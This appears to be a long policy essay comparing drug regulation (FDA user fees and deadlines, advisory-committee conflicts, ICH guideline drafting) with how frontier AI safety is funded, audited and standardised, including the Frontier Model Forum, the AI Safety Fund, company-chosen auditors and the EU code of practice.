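Strict conflict-of-interest rules for AI would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best, because they have worked for a developer, taken its money or tested its models with its permission. The reported candidates for SAFA posts include people with such ties. If one job is enough to disqualify someone, as it was for the Trump administration's first choice to run the government's AI testing centre, few candidates will be left, and some of them may know too little to notice when a developer is wrong.

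Drug regulators have also struggled to find expert advisers without conflicts of interest. When an FDA committee assessed the heart risks of muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, no cardiologist was present, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict. Kristina Capiak, a consultant interviewed by BioSpace, thinks the tighter limits on industry ties since 2025 may have deprived the FDA of specialist knowledge when it was already short of staff. The National Academies examined the subject decades ago in *Ensuring Committee Integrity* because David Kessler, then the FDA's commissioner, had found that conflicts were making it harder to use committees.

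But the FDA's record also suggests that a convenor can usually find more independent people than it first expects if it tries. Lurie and colleagues found that the share of voters with conflicts ranged from 10 percent on the committee for reproductive health drugs to 51 percent on the one for anaesthetics. Seven of the 16 committees kept it to 20 percent or less. Some fields of medicine have closer ties to industry than others, and the same is probably true within AI. Someone has to have worked with a developer to know much about how an unreleased model behaves, but a virologist can judge whether a model's laboratory advice is dangerous without having done so.

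Pham-Kanter found no clear bias among members with ties to several companies, so if experts were judging a single model, it would make sense for a forum to choose people who have advised two or three rival developers and avoid those tied to just one. This works much less well for a common threshold, because the developers then want roughly the same thing. An expert with ties to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI has no reason to favour one over another, but all three save money if the threshold is high. Lurie's finding that people with ties to competitors were also friendlier to the drug is consistent with this concern.

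A forum would do better to separate the people who give evidence from the people who make the judgement. The FDA lets company employees present their data and answer questions but not vote. An AI forum could do the same with developers' staff and the testers who depend on developers for access, while people without current ties decide how much risk is acceptable and where to set the threshold. Some people without financial ties will have strong opinions about AI, for or against it. The National Academies called this "intellectual bias" and treated it as a separate problem from financial conflicts. A forum can deal with it by choosing members who disagree with each other and publishing their reasons.

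Disclosure is the least a forum could ask of advisers with industry ties, and what they reveal depends on what the rule asks for. After the FDA began to require more information in 2002, advisers at its product meetings gave the type and value of nearly every conflict. But the rule did not ask for the names of competing companies, and the share of disclosures about competitors that named the company fell from 54 percent to 1 percent. Conflicts themselves became only slightly less common. An AI forum that required experts to declare "industry experience" would probably not be told the employer, the dates or any shares the expert still held.

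Some discussions of biological weapons have to stay private, so forums have good reason not to publish transcripts. They have much less reason to withhold the questions they asked or the number of experts who disagreed, and they could leave out a particular name if someone faced a real threat. Secrecy is not needed for the committee that the FMF formed on 4 December to define terms such as "audit", because those definitions would not help anyone build a weapon. The FMF could publish the committee's members, their ties and any objections along with the definitions.

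## Who pays, and what the money is tied to

Drug companies' fees covered 77 percent of what the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent on reviewing new drugs in the 2025 financial year. The companies also negotiate with the agency over what it will do in return, especially how fast it will work. Research on the fees suggests that the money sped up reviews by paying for more staff, and that the negotiated deadlines may have reduced safety somewhat. AI companies have more freedom than drug companies do. They support the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) and sit on its board, and under the White House accord each company chooses and pays the auditor that will check it.

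### What the drug fees buy

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2017), the FDA typically took 29 months to approve a new drug in the late 1980s. Companies, consumer groups and the agency all thought this was too slow. Patient advocates argued that people could die waiting, and manufacturers complained that the delay made it harder to recover their research costs. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies fees. In exchange, the FDA accepted performance goals, such as deciding on 90 percent of applications by a deadline. For a standard drug, the deadline was 12 months until 1997, when it fell to ten. For drugs that promise a significant advance, it is six months.

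The FDA can meet a deadline by rejecting the drug, and if it misses the deadline, the company still can't sell the drug. But missing too many deadlines would put at risk the fees that pay the agency's staff.

A company pays the FDA once when it applies and then every year for each approved drug it sells. RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees* gives the 2025 rates as $4.3 million for an application with clinical data and just over $400,000 a year for a drug on the market. The FDA pools the money, so a company's fee isn't set aside for reviewing its own product. Each year the agency uses a formula in the law to calculate the total it needs, then sets the fees to raise that amount. If it approved ten extra drugs, their makers would start paying the annual fee, but the next year's fees would come down for everyone. The FDA therefore has no direct financial reason to approve any particular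 drug.

Fee collections grew from $329 million over the first five years of the program to $1.46 billion in 2025 alone, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Reviews that year cost $1.76 billion, of which fees covered $1.36 billion and taxpayers $399 million. In 2008, fees covered about half of review costs.

By law, the FDA can use companies' fees only if taxpayers' spending on drug review stays at or above its 1997 level, adjusted for inflation. That minimum was $288 million in 2025. If Congress had cut its contribution to the minimum and the fees had stayed the same, companies would have paid about 83 percent of the cost of drug review. The minimum rises only with inflation, while the fees also rise with the number of applications and with each new promise the FDA makes to industry, so the companies' share will probably keep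 growing.

### The five-year bargain

PDUFA expires every five years. Before each renewal, FDA officials and industry representatives negotiate the performance goals and record them in a commitment letter. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* notes that other groups can give their views and that the public can comment on the agreement. Congress then passes a bill to renew the fees.

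The current law runs out on 30 September 2027, and the talks on its replacement are over. According to Orelli (2026), in *BIO 2026*, agreeing on the new letter took 127 negotiating sessions. Patient and consumer groups had seven meetings with the FDA over the same period. By early January 2026, the log on the FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page listed 57 sessions with industry and three with these groups. FDA minutes (2026) show that the seventh meeting, on 20 May, lasted half an hour and served to confirm that negotiations had ended. The groups asked whether the FDA would publish its recommended changes to the law as well as the letter. Officials agreed to consider it, since this would depart from past practice.

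The FDA published the proposed letter on 14 August 2026 and took comments until 16 October. It can still revise the letter before sending it to Congress by 15 January 2027 (Akin Gump, *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*, 2026). The review goals for new drugs stay the same, according to RAPS's *PDUFA VIII*. Some of the changes, such as encouraging companies to run early trials in the United States, reflect the Trump administration's priorities, and the FDA had brought several of these ideas to the talks. So industry does not write the letter alone, but it can question the agency on matters that no other outsider gets to discuss with it at such length. In February, for example, company representatives asked why the FDA's fee-funded payroll had gone up in a year of staff cuts (Eglovitch, *PDUFA VIII*, 2026).

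Congress then faces a choice like the one Romer and Rosenthal described for voters with a decrepit bridge. If it does nothing, the fees stop. The FDA's unspent fees at the end of the 2025 financial year would have covered about 11.5 weeks of work, after which the agency would have had to lose reviewers or find other money. Members of Congress therefore have a strong reason to pass a renewal even if they dislike parts of it. But unlike those voters, they can amend the bill, so the pressure to pass it also helps members with proposals to attach. BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants ‘America First’ on the table* (2025) notes that recent renewals have all taken unexpected turns, and predicts that politicians will use this one as a bargaining chip too.

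Aaron Mitchell, Niti Trivedi and Peter Bach argue in a 2022 *Medical Care* article, subtitled "Much More Than User Fees", that renewals of the user-fee law brought industry lower standards of evidence, faster approval and a larger part in the FDA's decisions. The 1997 renewal, for example, confirmed that the FDA could approve a drug on one good trial with supporting evidence, where it had usually wanted two. The 2012 law created the "breakthrough therapy" label, which gives promising drugs more of the agency's attention, and widened the use of accelerated approval, which relies on early signs of benefit.

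The pattern has exceptions. The 2007 renewal came after the painkiller Vioxx had left the market over heart risks, and it gave the FDA power to order safety studies and label changes after approval. Congress might also have passed some of the industry's favourite measures in separate bills. We can't tell from a list of what passed which measures would have failed without the fees, but a deadline every five years very likely made some difference.

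### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In March 2008 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a study of drug review deadlines by Evan James Zucker, Jerry Avorn and Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who later co-edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than other drugs. FDA officials replied that they could not replicate the numbers. One of them, Douglas Throckmorton, said the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before their deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, approval close to the deadline would be normal and not a sign of haste.

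KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter then admitted he and his colleagues had omitted four or five black-box warnings, the most serious kind on an American drug label. He said the FDA's own records had also missed a number of them, and he released his data. The new figures cover drugs approved between 1993 and 2005 and count those that later received a black-box warning or left the market for safety reasons.

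| | Approved near a deadline (88 drugs) | Approved at other times (226 drugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected | 15% | 5% |

The difference remained after the correction, but it depends on few drugs. The corrected percentages amount to about 13 drugs with serious problems among those approved near deadlines and 11 among the rest. If three of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rate near deadlines would be less than twice the rate elsewhere, instead of three times, so arguments over individual warnings mattered a good deal. Carpenter and the FDA must also have counted approvals differently, because only 28 percent of the drugs in his data were approved near a deadline.

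Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They first used 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate how likely a drug still under review was to be approved in each month. Once six-month deadlines existed, a priority drug was about eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four, and the likelihood fell almost twelvefold by month eight. Before the deadlines, approval had been less likely in month six than in month four or month eight. Approvals of standard drugs bunched in month 12 while the deadline was 12 months, then in month ten after Congress shortened it, though the drop after month ten was too small to be statistically certain. Because the peak moved when the deadline did, few explanations other than the deadline itself would account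 for it.

They then compared how 337 drugs submitted since 1993 fared after approval. For drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times those of the other drugs. If 5 percent of the other drugs received one, about 15 percent of the deadline drugs would. The odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high, but this figure is less reliable because withdrawals are rare. The comparison adjusted for the disease, the year, the company's experience, the drug's novelty and whether it had priority status.

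Hard cases may take longer to review, so drugs approved just before a deadline could be riskier even if nobody had rushed. Carpenter and colleagues tested this in a supplementary analysis that compared deadline drugs with drugs approved at a similar point in review before deadlines existed, and their results held. They suspect the damage occurs in the final weeks, when staff should be working out the label and the plan for managing risks. They acknowledge that deadlines could still be worthwhile overall if patients gain enough from faster decisions.

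Three FDA economists, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, disagreed again in *Time Enough for Safety*, saying that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables. With cleaner data and more variables, they found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. They worked for the agency being criticized, but Carpenter's 2008 admission gives their complaint about errors some weight. They object to the link with safety, but the bunching of approvals is much harder to dispute. So the deadlines almost certainly changed when the FDA decided, and probably made some decisions worse, though nobody has established by how much.

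### Speed, harm and benefit

The economist Mary Olson studied the speed of review directly instead of approvals near deadlines. In a 2002 study, she estimated that cutting a month from a drug's review was associated with about 1 percent more reports of serious adverse reactions and about 2 percent more reports of deaths. On that estimate, a drug reviewed in 12 months instead of 29 would have very roughly a sixth more reports of serious reactions. Her later work also linked faster reviews to more reported harm. Doctors, patients and companies choose whether to send these reports, so the numbers reflect how much attention a drug gets as well as how dangerous it is.

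Faster approval has another drawback, even when reviews are careful. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) presents as a success that about 70 percent of new medicines now get their first approval in the United States, whereas 70 percent once got it abroad. American patients get these drugs sooner, but they are also more often the first to experience side effects that used to show up in other countries.

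In 2008, Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and two colleagues estimated both the benefits and the harms of the fee program. They valued the earlier access to drugs it had made possible at the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. To estimate the harm, they looked at drugs submitted in the program's first ten years that later left the market for safety reasons. They attributed as much of the damage to the program as they plausibly could, which came to about 56,000 life-years. The estimated benefit was therefore 2.5 to 5.5 times the estimated harm.

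The 56,000 is an upper limit only for withdrawn drugs. It omits people harmed by drugs that stayed on sale with a stronger warning, and these drugs are more common than withdrawn ones. The benefit is also an economic estimate based on the value of drug sales, not a count of patients who lived longer. Even so, at the low end of the benefit estimate, the omitted harm would have to be larger than all the harm Philipson and colleagues counted to reverse the result. At the high end, it would have to be several times larger. The fee program probably benefited patients overall, though Carpenter found that part of it did some damage.

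### Money without the bargain

Philipson and colleagues evaluated the fees and deadlines together, so their estimate can't show whether the benefit to patients depended on the deadlines. Other evidence suggests that staffing mattered more. In 2003 Carpenter and three co-authors reported that extra FDA reviewers shortened approval times whether fees or taxes paid their salaries. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn concluded in 2008 that "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" would keep reviews equally efficient without the added safety risk, as quoted in Psychiatric Times. If they are right, a fee with no deadlines attached would have produced most of the gain in speed.

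Companies might not have agreed to such a fee, since the idea was to trade money for faster decisions. The realistic alternative in 1992 may have been a slow agency with few staff. The Chamber of Commerce credits the fees, and the predictability they brought, for today's median approval times of 12 months for standard drugs and eight for priority ones. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, adds that fees do not change any safety standard or force the FDA to take short cuts. That is true of the fees themselves, but the laws that renewed them changed what evidence the FDA could accept.

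The new commitment letter would soften the deadlines a little by allowing an optional, one-time extension of a drug's target date (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter*, 2026). An extension could help reviewers who have nearly finished but still disagree about a label. The drugs that receive one could provide evidence in the argument between Carpenter and the FDA's economists.

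How much of the budget comes from industry is a poor guide by itself. In 2022 the journalist Maryanne Demasi compared six drug regulators in the *BMJ*:

| Regulator | Share of budget from industry |
|---|---|
| Australia | 96% |
| European Union | 89% |
| United Kingdom | 86% |
| Japan | 85% |
| United States | 65% |
| Canada | 50.5% |

The American figure is lower than 77 percent because it covers the FDA's work on human drugs more broadly. Demasi asks whether regulators are "for hire", and the figures show that the United States is far from the most dependent on industry money. But six countries with different laws, markets and workloads are too few to show whether the regulators that take the most money are the most lenient. The six may differ more in what companies get to negotiate than in the percentages, and nobody has compared those negotiations in the same way.

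NICE, the English assessment body, also charges companies. Barham reports that the standard charge for an appraisal was £142,800 in 2022/23, with a lower rate for small companies. A company pays for the appraisal, not for a favourable result, and it can't bargain over how long the committee will take with its own drug, but it can decline to submit. Barham calculates that between April 2020 and October 2021 NICE spent about £7.6 million on appraisals and received £5.8 million, partly because companies had declined to submit. Thirteen missing submissions a year, the number in 2020/21, would cost NICE almost £1.9 million at the 2022/23 rate. The FDA does not have this problem, since companies must apply to it to sell a drug in the United States. A body that depends on fees from companies that are free to leave has a reason to keep them happy, even if the fees come with no conditions.

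### Sponsors and the choice of research subjects

Money can also influence what people study. In 2018, Alice Fabbri and three colleagues reviewed 36 studies of industry sponsorship and research agendas. Nineteen compared the subjects of sponsored and unsponsored research, and showed that companies tend to favour questions about products or processes they can sell. Seven used internal company documents to describe how industries had reshaped whole fields by funding topics that supported their legal and political positions. The other ten surveyed or interviewed researchers, most of whom knew that sponsors could affect their priorities. Every study in a field could be accurate while the field as a whole neglected a question that its sponsors would prefer to avoid.

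The AI Safety Fund, the joint research fund of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), is the nearest equivalent in frontier AI. The FMF describes it as a $12 million initiative that started in late 2023. The money came from the FMF's four founding companies and four philanthropic donors: the Packard and McGovern foundations, the science funder Schmidt Sciences, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. The annual report does not list individual contributions.

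| | First round | Second round (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 12 | 11 |
| Total | $4 million | More than $5.2 million |
| Subjects | Biosafety tests, dangerous capabilities, deceptive behaviour by AI | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents, synthetic content |

The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit that specialises in bringing opposing groups together, used to manage the fund. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the FMF took over. The developers' own association now decides which outside researchers receive the developers' money. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

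The list of subjects only partly matches what one would expect from Fabbri's review. The FMF already works on biology and cybersecurity, but it has no workstream for model autonomy, the domain that includes deceptive behaviour. Synthetic content, such as faked images or voices, is not a weapons risk. The FMF chose that subject after Meridian had left, so the change of manager did not obviously narrow the fund's interests. Neither round lists addiction, lost skills or manipulation by chatbots, although a grant on synthetic content could touch on manipulation.

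The fund has paid for results that developers might not have wanted. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, built by the non-profit SecureBio. The test has 322 questions, with photographs and micrographs, on solving problems in the virus laboratory. When it came out in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. The test has since been available to companies, regulators and academics. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models would help someone make a bacterial weapon.

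Both projects produced tests, which developers need anyway for their own safety frameworks. A study of whether companies follow those frameworks would be more uncomfortable for the donors, and the list includes no such subject. The easiest way to find out whether the fund avoids awkward questions would be for it to publish the subjects of rejected proposals, without the applicants' names.

### Paying for a standards body

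The FMF's revenue rose from $2 million to $3 million in the 2025 financial year, about a five-hundredth of what the FDA collects in drug fees. Programmes took 61 percent of the FMF's spending in one of those years and 55 percent in the other, and most of the rest went on administration. The cost of funding the FMF is trivial for companies that spend billions on computing, but losing a member would matter much more to the FMF. If the six firms on its board each paid an equal share, one departure would remove a sixth of its income. Drug companies can't threaten the FDA in this way, because the law sets their fees.

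A standards body that does real testing would need far more money. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the funding for the body he proposed, and the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would presumably depend on its founders too. If three developers each gave such a body $10 million a year and one left after failing a test, the body would lose a third of its budget, and its staff would remember this when they tested the next founder's model. If a law required the payments, the developer could still complain, but it would have to keep paying.

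The United States already has a body that works roughly like this. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Listed companies pay for it through a compulsory charge, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget. The companies do not negotiate every five years over how fast or how strictly the board will work.

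Any fee for testing AI models would also raise the question of deadlines. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would hand over their models up to 30 days before release, which would allow a much shorter review than any the FDA conducts. A drug stays off the market if the FDA runs late, but a developer can release its model even if a voluntary tester hasn't finished. Testers would therefore feel even more pressure to finish on time than drug reviewers do, and would probably cut short or skip whatever they had left until the end. A developer could agree to wait for the results however long they took, but it would give up a great deal if its rivals did not do the same.

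| Arrangement | Who pays | What the payers can influence |
|---|---|---|
| FDA drug review | Companies, as the law requires | Performance goals, every five years |
| NICE appraisal | The company whose drug NICE appraises | Whether to submit at all |
| PCAOB | Listed companies, as the law requires | No regular negotiation |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its member firms | The whole programme, through the board |
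| AI Safety Fund | Four developers and four philanthropic donors | Choice of grants, through the FMF since 2025 |
| Auditors under the accord | The company being audited | Choice of auditor and terms of the contract |

### Auditors that companies choose

Stan reports that the six companies that signed the White House accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire external auditors. Each company picks its own auditor and agrees on the fee and contract with it.

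A company that chooses its own auditor can get a weak audit even if every auditor is honest and follows the rules. Suppose a developer's safeguards have a serious weakness, and four audit firms are willing to take the job. Three use methods that would find the weakness and one does not. Random assignment would give a 75 percent chance of finding it. If the developer can interview all four about their methods, it can choose the fourth, and the chance falls to zero. Auditors also face pressure after the first contract, because a firm that delivers a harsh report may not be hired again.

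A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this arrangement can distort results. Industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had their readings spot-checked. They reported in 2013 that auditors hired by the plants had regularly recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The randomly assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely to report emissions over the limit as within it, and the plants they audited later polluted less.

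The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, how they were paid and how their work was checked all at once, so it can't separate the effects of the three changes. An inspector can repeat a smoke measurement in an afternoon, but two competent people may disagree for weeks about whether an AI model's safeguards are adequate. Random assignment and central payment might therefore be easier to copy in AI than the spot checks. But vaguer standards also make it easier for a friendly auditor to be lenient, so the distortion in AI could well be worse.

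The most detailed proposals for auditing AI developers came eight months before the accord, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The paper recommends that auditors disclose every financial relationship with the companies they audit, that standard terms of engagement stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people have to wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction. It also calls for urgent exploration of payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients. An "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB would have the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards.

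Brundage and colleagues also grade audits by how much confidence they justify, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels that has no counterpart in the accord. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, though they say this is not yet feasible. They recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, for all frontier developers, and the second for the leading developers in the near term. The second level uses more confidential information, relies less on the company's word and examines the organisation as a whole.

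The paper's list of what auditors should examine is longer than the FMF's list of risks. Alongside misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, it includes harms that emerge from how people use AI, such as addiction and the encouragement of self-harm. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so their field would gain from a rule requiring more audits. But the recommendations on disclosure and cooling-off periods would restrict those same organisations, so they are harder to attribute to self-interest.

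Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. The accord does not change this, but the six companies could improve on it in their first contracts without waiting for a new institution. A company could hire its auditor for three years with no right to end the contract early, publish the fee, and name any other firms it interviewed. It could also let the auditor publish its conclusions without the company's approval, after a fixed period for correcting errors and removing details that would help an attacker.

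## How a forum's wording becomes official policy

The drug industry helped found the body that writes international rules for testing medicines. Industry associations still help choose the topics and draft the text, although only regulators vote on the final version. In AI, developers invented the published safety framework in 2023, and by the end of 2025 the European Union and California had written it into official rules. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) mostly supplied detail after the idea had spread. Lawmakers added penalties and reporting duties but largely left each company to decide how much risk is acceptable.

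### The drug body that industry co-founded

A regulator and an industry association from each of the United States, Europe and Japan founded the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) in April 1990 to replace three sets of drug-testing requirements with one. The European association, EFPIA, hosted the first meeting in its Brussels offices. *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world* (Abraham and Ballinger, 2012) notes that the manufacturers' international federation ran the secretariat.

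Patients had no seat at ICH. In its *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021), Fernand Sauer, a former European Commission representative there, recalls that the founding regulators thought the World Health Organization was best placed to speak for patients, and that he approached it himself about becoming an observer. Global patient organisations can now apply for observer status, but in June 2021 none was among the 33 observers or the 18 members, six of which were industry associations.

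| Stage | What happens | Industry members' part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing topics | The Management Committee ranks proposals and the Assembly approves them | They propose topics, and those on the committee rank them |
| Concept paper | A small working group defines the problem and the scope | They may appoint an expert, and may lead the group if the topic was theirs |
| Step 1 | Experts write a draft that all can accept | Their experts negotiate and sign |
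| Step 2a | All members seek consensus on the draft | They take part |
| Step 2b | Regulators adopt the draft for consultation | None |
| Step 3 | Regulators collect public comments and the experts revise the text | Their experts help with the revision |
| Step 4 | Regulators adopt the final guideline | No vote |
| Step 5 | Each regulator puts it into effect at home | None |

Industry has most of its influence before the first vote. The party that proposes a successful topic is usually asked to outline the concept paper, and its expert typically leads the small group that writes the paper. The concept paper sets the limits of the later guideline, and the people who wrote it generally go on to draft that guideline. Regulators also have protections at this stage. A regulator chairs each group and can call meetings for regulators only. The three founding regulators may each appoint two experts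 to a group, while most other members may appoint one.

The text is hard to change once the members have agreed on it. The FDA's *Procedure for Review and Clearance of ICH Guidelines* (2024) allows staff to make only minor editorial changes when the agency publishes an ICH guideline as its own guidance. More significant changes need fresh approval from all the parties. With an ordinary FDA guidance, reviewing offices can still ask for major policy changes at this stage. For ICH guidelines, the agency therefore tries to settle its internal disagreements before its experts sign the draft, and a senior official in each office concerned normally gets two weeks to object.

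Companies and individuals outside ICH mainly enter the process at Step 3, according to ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers. They comment on a draft that the regulators and the largest industry associations have already accepted. Their comments can still change the draft, but they have to persuade a group whose members have spent months or years reaching a compromise.

ICH's members had adopted all of its guidelines by 2012 (Berman, 2012). Like the FDA's agreement with its advisory committees, this record is a poor measure of industry's influence, because regulators may have blocked everything they disliked during the drafting. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) objected from the standpoint of countries that had no part in the drafting, calling the process a "creeping privatization" of international regulation. The process affected developing countries through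 the standards their own manufacturers had to meet.

### How the cancer tests changed

The sociologists Abraham and Reed, in *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development* (2002), studied the toxicology standards that ICH set in the 1990s. They concluded that regulators and large drug companies had used talk of innovation and scientific progress to justify looser safety tests. They found no scientific basis for ICH's claim that its changes would preserve safety and bring patients better drugs sooner, and thought it highly implausible that the weaker tests would help patients.

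The cancer tests show how this could happen. Regulators used to expect companies to test new drugs for tumours in both rats and mice for 18 to 24 months. According to Abraham and Ballinger, regulators in North America, Western Europe and Japan already shared this standard by the late 1970s, so ICH had nothing to harmonise. Industry and the European regulators nevertheless proposed dropping the long mouse test, arguing that mouse tumours were a poor guide to human risk. The FDA refused on the grounds that substances that cause cancer in two species are the most likely to endanger people.

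The two sides compromised in 1997. Companies could replace the long mouse test with a six-month test on genetically engineered mice, which were supposed to develop tumours faster. Nobody had yet shown that the new tests could identify carcinogens reliably, as some of ICH's experts acknowledged. The FDA could have kept its existing rule for drugs sold in the United States, but it still accepted an unproven test, perhaps because it valued a common standard for its own sake.

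Industry then ran the studies that were meant to validate the tests. Thirty companies, mainly drug makers, provided the core funding for a $35 million programme involving 55 laboratories. All nine members of its steering committee came from industry, and some had argued for abolishing the long mouse test. The committee chose 21 substances, of which six cause cancer in humans and 15 do not. The new tests identified the human carcinogens in only 17 of 32 attempts, missed them in nine and gave unclear results in six. They cleared every substance that causes cancer in neither rodents nor people.

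The choice of substances mattered because it affects how accurate a test appears. Suppose a test catches 53 percent of carcinogens and clears 90 percent of harmless substances. With six carcinogens and 15 harmless substances, it classifies about 79 percent of them correctly. With 15 carcinogens and six harmless substances, it classifies about 64 percent correctly. A former senior FDA scientist told Abraham and Ballinger that regulators would have chosen different substances but went along with industry's selection.

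Companies had reasons to want a test that seldom found cancer. The shorter test saved around $750,000 per drug, and reaching the market a year earlier could be worth far more. By the mid-2000s, the most popular of the new tests had been negative for all five drugs submitted with it to the European regulator and for 16 of the 17 submitted to the FDA. Most of those 16 had tested positive in both long rat studies and laboratory tests for genetic damage. Regulators then asked for 25 animals of each sex at each dose instead of 15, to make the test more sensitive.

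Abraham and Ballinger interpret this as regulatory capture followed by a recovery once the regulators' scientific reputation was in danger. Regulators and companies say instead that they were learning together. Shared learning does not easily explain the industry-only steering committee or the delay in acting on results that already looked poor at the validation stage. But the 53 percent figure makes the new standard look worse than it was, because companies still had to run the long rat study. American government scientists found that the two tests together did better than the new one alone. Nobody has shown that a patient developed cancer because of the change, and it would be extremely hard to find out.

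### Duplicate tests and the later reform

ICH's defenders say that before 1990 companies had to repeat studies to satisfy different countries, which delayed treatments and used more animals. Now one set of data can support applications to many regulators. This benefit is real and is probably the main reason ICH has lasted. But it does not address the complaint about the cancer tests, since the regulators had already agreed on those.

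ICH's governance also changed. In 2012 its steering committee, which included industry, gave regulators the final say on adopting guidelines. In 2015 ICH became a Swiss non-profit with an Assembly of all its members, and it opened membership to more countries and industry groups. If the Assembly can't reach consensus on adopting a guideline, only regulators may vote. The rules on who can propose topics changed much less. Under the older rules, described in VNRAS's *Introduction to ICH Website* (2017), any party or observer could propose one. Industry members still can.

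Regulators did test a later proposal about cancer studies before ICH adopted it. Drug companies had supplied data on 182 compounds suggesting that the long rat study was often unnecessary too, because earlier evidence could predict its result. *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues, 2024) describes how companies predicted the outcome of their own rat studies without seeing any results. Regulators then assessed the predictions without knowing the company or the drug, and industry's experts did not attend those discussions.

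Of the 45 drugs in the final sample, companies said the rat study would add nothing for 31, and in seven of those cases no regulator agreed. All the regulators agreed with the company in 12 cases, so about 27 percent of the 45 studies could have been skipped. Companies also read ambiguous findings more favourably than regulators did. Regulators called eight results unclear, and companies had reported seven of those as negative. One drug that regulators had put in the lowest-risk group caused uterine cancer in rats at about twice the exposure expected in patients.

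ICH adopted the new approach in August 2022, with criteria that drew on these results. The regulators were reporting on their own work, so they had some interest in showing that it was careful, but readers can see how often they disagreed with industry. That was much harder to learn from the earlier validation programme. The study began in 2013, so the new constitution from the 2015 reform can't explain it. The regulators' bad experience with the mouse tests may have mattered more. Industry proposed the change and provided much of the evidence for it, but no longer controlled the test of whether it was safe.

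### From company policy to a public promise

AI has no equivalent of ICH's numbered steps, but one rule, that developers must publish their frontier safety frameworks, has gone through a similar sequence.

Anthropic published the first well-known policy of this kind in September 2023. That month METR, then called ARC Evals, published a general account of how such policies could work. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that autumn and included the idea in its own guidance. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google with a framework in May 2024. The FMF was only a few months old when Anthropic's policy appeared, so the idea came from its member companies rather than the forum itself.

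At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as firms from China, the Gulf, France and South Korea that do not belong to the FMF. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

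The commitments invited companies to take advice on their thresholds, including from their home governments, but let each company decide and set no penalty for non-compliance. By March 2025, 20 companies had signed, and METR counted 12 companies with published policies. Public promises evidently changed what some companies did, though several of those with policies would probably have written one anyway.

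The FMF opened its workstream on safety frameworks in August 2024, three months after Seoul, and in November published a brief on what a framework should contain. At this stage the FMF turned a short promise into shared categories and methods, which can matter a great deal later if officials look for a ready-made definition of good practice.

### Who had access to the EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but leaves the details to a code of practice. The act allows the Commission's AI Office to invite model providers and national authorities to take part in writing the code, while civil society groups, academics and other companies may "support the process".

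The European Commission describes the result as the work of 13 independent experts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including developers, small firms, academics, rights holders and civil society organisations. The experts led four working groups and published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Unlike at ICH, the companies did not write the text. One of the experts was Yoshua Bengio, who had long warned about the dangers of advanced AI and was unlikely to do what the developers asked.

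In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, and the German group LobbyControl objected in a joint account that the large developers were invited to special workshops with the experts, while most other participants joined large online meetings where they submitted written questions and voted on which should be answered. The groups argued that this privileged access had helped the companies weaken the text. The Commission publicly described the workshops as a way to inform each round of drafting, and said it would share minutes with the other participants.

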